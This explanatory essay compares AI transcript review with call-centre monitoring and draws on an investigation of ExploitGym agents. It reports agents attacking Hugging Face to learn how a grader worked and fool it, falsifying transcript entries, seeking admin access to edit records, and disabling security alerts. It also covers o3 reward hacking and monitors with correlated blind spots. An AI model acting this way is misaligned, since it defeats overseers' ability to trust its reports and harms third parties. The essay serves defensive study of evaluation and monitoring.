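Many of the transcripts were millions of tokens long. If the average was two million, one person would need about 70 working years to read them all. The team instead had GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading, using about $400,000 in free credits for OpenAI's models, or roughly $300 per transcript. Sol searched every transcript for twelve kinds of behaviour, such as attempts to deceive people, and picked out passages for the investigators to read.

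METR describes these AI readers as often unreliable. One left a large amount of data out of a draft figure, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. They also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents they were reading about. For example, when an agent submitted malicious code to Hugging Face under a harmless description, the reader's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive.

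Sol was also an awkward choice of reader because it was one of the models under investigation. The team did not catch Sol lying, but was not confident that they would have noticed if it had. Sol's analysis was well over a thousand pages long, far more than three people could check in six days.

OpenAI also had some control over the investigation. It agreed the questions with the team, set the dates and could remove confidential information from the report. The team took no payment apart from the credits, and says that, apart from the removals noted in the report, OpenAI took out nothing important to the team's conclusions.

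### What the agents wanted

The transcripts suggest that stealing answers was not the agents' main motive. Security logs can show that someone used stolen credentials and copied private data, and from that alone, stealing answers would be the natural explanation.

Within hours of setting up the message board, the agents had found a way to work out the flag for any task. They could have submitted these flags for full marks. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and believed that a grader would read their transcripts and reject any flag obtained in the wrong way. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how this grader worked, so that they could fool it. OpenAI was not using such a grader. Nobody could have learned from a score or a security log that the agents attacked because of a mistaken belief.

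The investigators had an AI reader list the motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It found that 97 wanted access to the scorer or information about it, and 89 wanted solutions or records of earlier attempts. About 60 mainly wanted to learn about the scorer, and about 30 mainly wanted solutions or records. The team did not have time to check these labels in detail, and an agent's written reasoning may leave out some of its motives. Still, the agents kept studying the scorer long after they had the flags, which supports the overall finding.

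The agents' motive affects what needs fixing. ExploitGym estimates that 30–40% of its target programs cannot be broken into through the specified flaw, and the agents that began looking for ways to cheat had usually received one of these impossible tasks. If OpenAI had treated the attack only as a theft of answers, it might have protected the answers better and left the impossible tasks in place. But the faulty tasks do not excuse the attack. Agents often wrote that their actions were outside their task, and some questioned whether those actions were ethical. A search of all the transcripts found only three to six agents that considered alerting a person, and none alerted anyone.

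### Altered and missing records

At least 20% of the agents expressed a clear interest in changing their transcripts, because they expected a grader to read them. The team found 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total, with entries that agents had falsified. The falsifications were all small tests and were easy to recognise once someone looked for them, but an earlier search for deception had missed them.

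The true share is probably higher, because the search also missed some cases the investigators knew about. A more serious worry is that a skilful alteration might leave no trace. METR looked for subtler or more extensive changes and found none. It also argues that if agents had gone from simple tests to perfect concealment, some intermediate attempts should have been visible. That argument is reasonable, but it weakens as agents get better at hiding their first attempts.

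The messages had a similar weakness. OpenAI copied them on 20 July, but by 19 July agents had gained administrator access that could have let them edit or delete messages. The investigators had seen only failed attempts to do this and thought significant changes unlikely. But they could not check, because they had no transcripts from the days just before OpenAI made the copy.

Records can also be incomplete without any attempt to hide activity. Most of the transcripts were missing a small amount of activity, partly because the agents' software environments sometimes reset. Infobae describes a separate case in which an agent switched off security alerts at OpenAI. A user had told it not to send messages on Slack, a workplace chat service, and it applied that instruction to the alerts too.

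### Protecting the evidence

The most basic protection is to keep records where the agent cannot reach them. Some ExploitGym agents edited or deleted logs they could access, but this did not affect the transcripts the investigators read, because a separate system had produced them. However, the falsified entries were in these transcripts too. A safely stored record can still be false if the agent can influence what goes into it, so the system that observes the agent's actions also has to be outside the agent's control. Investigators should copy the records as soon as they suspect a problem.

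A second protection is to recompute results independently instead of trusting the transcript. When a grader marked some of Fable 5.2's runs as cheating, peralice skimmed the model's explanations and at first suspected the grader was faulty. On a closer look, peralice found that the model had misstated the numbers in its own code. Someone who reruns the submitted program on a clean machine doesn't have to rely on the model's explanation.

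Rechecking a random sample of entries is likely to catch widespread falsification but likely to miss a single false entry. If an evaluator independently rechecks 5% of entries, an agent that falsifies 60 of them has about a 95% chance of being caught at least once. An agent that falsifies only the entry that determines its score has a 5% chance of being caught, so the evaluator should always recheck that entry.

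Inspectors can also avoid revealing what they will inspect and when. The ExploitGym agents tried to falsify the record of their actions because they expected a grader to examine it. Their reasoning, which they seemed to assume nobody would grade, became the main evidence of their motives. A search found no sign that they had tried to manipulate it to fool the scorer.

For models, the closest equivalent of an unannounced visit is sampling records of finished real work, as OpenAI did when it compared its test with real coding sessions. The model has no artificial scenario to recognise. But evaluators must wait for misbehaviour to occur where it can do real harm, and unlike in a test they had designed, they may not know the right answer in advance.

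## Where workplace inspection and transcript review are alike and where they differ

Many call centres record their calls, and supervisors routinely listen to a few from each call handler. A recorded call is the closest match in most workplaces to an AI system's transcript, because it preserves a whole piece of work that a reviewer can replay. Language models can now score every call, so call centres are moving from small samples checked by hand to automated reading, much as AI evaluators have.

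### Reviewing recorded calls

Brown, Gans and colleagues (2005), in *Statistical Analysis of a Telephone Call Center*, examined a year of calls to an Israeli bank. From January to October 1999, 7% of the calls that staff answered lasted less than ten seconds. The manager found that most of these calls were short because staff were hanging up on customers to get extra rest, and took steps to stop it in October. In November and December, the share fell to 2%. Brown and colleagues say this is not uncommon and often results from incentives that overemphasise short calls, but they do not say whether this bank had such incentives.

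Call centres usually keep averages over periods such as half an hour, which could easily have hidden the problem. Five extra near-instant calls in every hundred would lower the average call length by about 5%, which would look like a small gain in efficiency. The bank could see the short calls because it had a record of each one.

Danieli, Balamurali and colleagues, in *Summarizing Behaviour*, say that traditional reviews often cover only 2 to 10 calls per worker per month. They also had professional reviewers score the same calls, including 288 to the Paris public transport authority. The reviewers agreed perfectly on whether staff had followed the opening procedure, with a kappa of 1.0. Kappa was 0.08, barely better than chance, for whether staff had listened actively and asked relevant questions, and −0.13, worse than chance, for whether they had used positive words.

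Kappa can be low even when reviewers usually agree, if almost every call passes, and 268 of the 288 calls passed on listening. But the reviewers seldom failed the same calls, which would still be a problem for a manager trying to find the few failures. Each reviewer may have applied their own standard consistently. When two of them rescored 60 calls each, up to three months later, their verdicts were fairly consistent with their earlier ones.

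Danieli and colleagues suggest asking about one thing at a time, for example by separating listening from asking relevant questions. *Call Calibration*, a US government guide, suggests that reviewers score the same five or six calls, compare results and repeat until their scores are close, which may take many sessions. People who read AI transcripts could do the same before labelling runs.

Automated review can improve the feedback that staff receive. *The Janus face of artificial intelligence feedback* (Tong, Jia and colleagues, 2021) describes a trial at a financial company whose staff phoned people with overdue debts. The company randomly assigned 265 recent recruits to receive daily feedback from either a manager or an AI system. Each recruit made 100 calls a day, and the reviewer checked five of them. A manager had to review about 110 calls a day, which left just over four minutes per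 call in an eight-hour day.

The AI system reported about 24 mistakes in each feedback email, compared with 11 from managers. Recruits who received the AI feedback collected 12.9% more money, so much of that feedback was probably useful, although reporting more mistakes does not necessarily mean detecting them better. The company also misled some recruits about whether AI or a manager had written their feedback. Recruits who believed their feedback came from AI collected 5.4% less than those who believed it came from a manager. Even so, recruits who knowingly received AI feedback collected about 7% more than those who knowingly received a manager's.

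The trial does not show the value of scoring every call, because the company limited the AI system to the same five calls a day. Money collected is also a proxy, and a poor measure of how fairly staff treated the people they phoned.

Automated scores can also depend on details that should not matter. Mayilvaghanan, Gupta and Kumar (2026), in *Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of LLM-Based Contact Center Agent Quality Assurance System*, had 18 language models answer yes-or-no questions about 3,000 real calls, then changed one such detail, such as the call handler's name or past scores, and asked again. Depending on the model, 5.4% to 13.0% of verdicts reversed. Telling the models to be fair helped only a little. The researchers work for a company that sells call-centre software, so they had little reason to exaggerate the problem. Hiding names and past scores from the automated reviewer is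 a simple precaution. Evaluators of AI could likewise hide which model produced a transcript.

### One shortcut in two settings

Suppose a call handler takes 1,000 calls a month and has to keep the average below 5.5 minutes. Nine calls in ten are ordinary and take 5 minutes, but the tenth is hard and takes 15, so handling every call fully would average 6 minutes. The handler starts cutting off half of the hard callers after a minute. The average falls to 5.3 minutes, which meets the target, but 50 customers a month get no help.

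*Surveillance and Algorithmic Control in the Call Center* (Christl, 2023) summarises a study of four British call centres that set such targets, with similar limits on average call length. Supervisors intervened in any call longer than ten minutes, and some centres paid bonuses for meeting targets.

Suppose a coding model attempts 1,000 different tasks. On 50 of them, it can open the file that contains the test answers, and it writes a program that looks up those answers instead of computing them. The program passes every test but fails on any other input.

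In both cases, 5% of the work is bad, so a reviewer has to check 59 random cases for a 95% chance of finding a bad one. At ten minutes each, that takes about ten hours. A supervisor who hears five calls a month would need about a year to check that many. Other kinds of inspection can be much quicker.

| Inspection | What it would find | Cost | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manager sits beside the call handler | Slow software or confusing rules that make hard calls long | An hour or more | Cut-off calls, because few people would hang up in front of a manager |
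| Supervisor hears 5 random calls | A cut-off call, 23% of the time | 50 minutes | Usually everything |
| Supervisor hears 10 very short calls | Almost certainly several cut-off calls | Under half an hour | Hard callers whom the handler sends to the wrong department |
| Person reads 5 random runs | A program with copied answers, 23% of the time | 50 minutes | Usually everything |
| Language model reads all 1,000 runs | Most of the copied answers | About $25, plus time to check flags | Tricks that look like ordinary code |
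| Someone tests the programs on new inputs | All 50 programs with copied answers | Time to write the new tests | Why a program failed, since honest mistakes fail too |

The supervisor's third option works because cut-off calls are short. If 30 legitimate calls a month also end within about a minute, there are 80 short calls in all, and a sample of ten would include about six that the handler cut off. But a handler who knew about this check could keep hard callers talking for three minutes and then promise to ring back. The call log would look normal, and the recording might too. To catch this, the supervisor would have to check whether anyone rang back.

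The price in the fifth row assumes 20,000-token runs at GPT-5's price. If the monitor were about as accurate as METR's, with 85% recall and a 5% false positive rate, it would raise about 90 flags. Checking them would take 15 hours, longer than reading 59 random runs, but it would find about 42 of the 50 bad programs, compared with about three from the random runs. *EvilGenie* suggests that a monitor might do better on a trick as blatant as this one. Its language-model judge was highly effective in unambiguous cases, and hidden tests improved detection only slightly.

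After finding the shortcut, the supervisor still has to ask why the handler cut people off, because the reason could be the target, exhaustion or abuse from customers. The developer can remove the answer file and rerun the 50 tasks to see how many the model can solve without it.

### What carries over

Nobody can find either shortcut later from the monthly average or the pass rate alone, so a call centre should keep the length of each call and at least a sample of recordings, and a developer should keep full transcripts.

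Inspectors in both settings can also notice faults that nobody has listed. A supervisor who listens for cut-off calls might learn that most of the difficult callers are confused by the same new bill, and rewriting the bill might do more good than disciplining anyone. Automated scoring usually covers a fixed set of questions, so somebody should keep listening to some calls or reading some runs without a scoring form.

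Neither kind of inspection helps if nobody acts on what it finds, as hospital managers found when they collected safety problems faster than staff could solve them. The bank acted, and the very short calls became much rarer. But after a fix, the inspector should look for new forms of the same behaviour. Staff who know their manager counts calls under ten seconds can hang up after eleven, and a model that can no longer read the answer file may find the answers somewhere else.

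### Whole runs and repeated runs

A manager on a gemba walk sees perhaps an hour of a month's work. A transcript normally covers a whole run, so its reader can trace a failure in the last step to a mistake in the first. But a transcript usually ends when the model submits its work, so it doesn't show whether a program the model wrote worked for its users. Similarly, a recording of a customer service call doesn't show whether the customer's refund arrived. Even an inspector with complete records should follow a few cases to their outcome, by using the software or phoning the customer.

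Developers can also repeat a run with one thing changed. METR did this with a task on which o3 kept cheating. It ran the model 20 times with each of four added instructions and found that telling o3 not to cheat made almost no difference. *Reproducing METR's RE-Bench reward hacking results*, a one-week course project, found that o3 cheated in 10 out of 10 runs on a similar task. Clearer instructions did not help, but an instruction that described more of the situation reduced the cheating to 3 runs out of 10. If that instruction had no effect, a drop this large would happen only about once in 650 tries. The project used a language model to detect the cheating, so its counts may be slightly off.

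A worker who has handled a call can't handle it again as if it were new, so an employer has to compare groups of people to learn what causes a behaviour. The trial of AI feedback needed 265 recruits and a month. A call centre that suspects its time limit makes workers cut callers off could drop the limit for half its teams and compare how often it happens in each half. Experiments take a developer so little effort that it makes sense to rerun a task with changes before deciding that a model cheated because of its instructions, its tools or a leaked answer.

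### Copies of a model and individual workers

Every copy of a model has the same parameters, so if one copy finds an exploit, others given the same task are likely to find it too. METR's counts for o3 on RE-Bench show how concentrated such exploits can be.

| Task | Runs with reward hacking | Runs to read for a 95% chance of seeing one |
|---|---|---|
| Speeding up a model-training script | 21 of 21 | 1 |
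| Building a system to solve programming problems | 12 of 28 | 6 |
| Speeding up a program for a graphics chip | 6 of 24 | 11 |
| All other tasks | 0 of 55 | – |

Reading a few runs of an affected task was enough to find a case, but the other tasks had none to find, so a developer with limited time should spread its reading over many tasks.

Workers vary more than runs of the same AI system do, so a manager who catches one call handler hanging up on customers learns little about the others. If the centre employs 100 people and the manager wants a 95% chance of catching each one who cuts off 5% of calls, reviewers have to hear 59 calls from each person, or 5,900 in total, which takes about 980 hours. But a manager who only wants to know whether the target is doing harm can pool everyone's calls. If 5% of all calls are cut off, 59 random calls from the whole centre give the same 95% chance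 of hearing at least one.

A shared exploit is also easier to fix. Closing a loophole in a task stops every copy of the model from using it there, whereas a call centre may have to retrain or persuade people one at a time. But the next version of the model may behave differently, so the developer has to inspect that version too.

Researchers seldom compare workplace inspection with transcript review. METR comes close when it notes that the people who did its tasks almost never cheated the way o3 did. But it thinks the people might have behaved more like models if they had not had easier ways to cheat.

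### Asking workers and respecting their privacy

A model may write out its reasoning while it works, although it may leave out the part that matters. A worker's reasons are usually not on record, so the inspector has to ask. Christl cites a survey of 2,066 call-centre workers in the United States, in which about 80% said that customers often blamed them for things beyond their control, and most reported problems such as system crashes. A reviewer who scores a bad call without speaking to the worker could easily blame the wrong cause.

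Workers can also report problems before anyone inspects, which gives employers good reason to protect staff who speak up. Whistleblowers prompted the investigation of waiting times in Phoenix, and a constable helped start the inquiry into police records. None of the agents in the Hugging Face incident alerted a person, so a developer cannot count on its models to report one another.

Employers also have to consider how inspection affects workers. *Collective Voice and Worker Well-being* (O'Brady and Doellgast, 2021) surveyed 1,894 unionised call-centre workers in the United States. Workers were less emotionally exhausted where they considered the monitoring fair and managers used it to help them improve. In the survey Christl cites, however, most workers said managers used the data mainly for discipline. Equitable Growth's *How union contracts are protecting U.S. workers from automated management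 and surveillance* (2026) reports that workers under more intense automated monitoring were more likely to feel they had to work at an unsafe pace, and to report anxiety and injuries. None of these surveys can establish cause, since exhausted workers may be more likely to consider monitoring unfair, and employers with harsh working conditions may also monitor more.

Dencik, Brand and Metcalfe (2026), in *Decentering Tech in the Datafied Work*, interviewed 34 call-centre workers in Britain and Greece. The workers were worried about new monitoring tools but traced their concerns mostly to company culture, business models and relations with managers, which suggests that the technology itself may not be the main problem.

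Some workers have won limits on monitoring. *Negotiating limits on algorithmic management in digitalised services* describes how worker representatives at telecommunications companies in Germany and Norway acted to protect staff privacy from AI-based monitoring. In an interview with the DeGroote School of Business, O'Brady says that union contracts can restrict monitoring, and that some managers are not allowed to use performance data to discipline workers. Such a rule could also make inspection more accurate, because staff would have less reason to hide mistakes.

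A developer can read every line of a test run without intruding on anyone, but transcripts of real use contain the words of customers, who have a claim to privacy.

### How quickly the inspected adapt

Workers learn from each inspection, as hospital staff did when they came to recognise student hygiene auditors. A finished model doesn't learn from an evaluation unless its developer trains it on the results or the test leaks into later training data. An evaluator can therefore repeat a test on the same model many times, which would soon stop working with people.

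A model that is rewarded for satisfying a monitor can learn to evade it within a single training run, so the developer has to keep rechecking the monitor, whereas police inspectors can return to a force every few years.

### When the reader shares the model's blind spots

A supervisor who used to answer the phones may regard a bad habit as normal because everyone had it. An AI model that reviews transcripts may similarly overlook mistakes that it tends to make itself. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that language models tend to make the same mistakes, especially if they are accurate or come from the same developer. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable.

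Changing the type of AI judge may not help much. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with another kind of AI judge and found that both made largely the same errors, even when the researchers paid for more capable versions. This may be because the judges learned the same habits in training, or because the instructions left out conventions that the human raters followed.

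*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) measured an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of three companies' models on 568 questions. It cites typical correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 between people. The comparison is rough because the human figure comes from other research and because a surprising event makes almost every forecaster wrong in the same direction.

Correlation matters because it reduces the benefit of a second reader. Suppose each of two monitors misses a share m of bad runs, and the correlation between their misses is ρ. Then:

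share that both miss = m² + ρm(1 − m)

If two monitors each miss 20% of failures and their misses are independent, both will miss the same failure only 4% of the time. That rises to about 7% if their misses have a correlation of 0.2, and to about 16% if the correlation is 0.77, in which case the second monitor adds very little. The figure for forecasts may not apply to transcripts, but an evaluator can measure the correlation by giving both monitors the same hand-labelled runs.

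Combining an AI reader with a different kind of check is therefore safer than combining it with another AI reader. For the coding model, that could mean testing programs on new inputs and having a person read some of the runs that the monitor cleared. The same applies in call centres where AI systems now answer the phone. Singh, Purwar and Srivastava (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge for Voice-Agent Evaluation*, compared GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 with human reviewers on such calls. They recommend leaving people to judge whatever depends on context, even though they work for Sprinklr, a company with an interest in automated evaluation.
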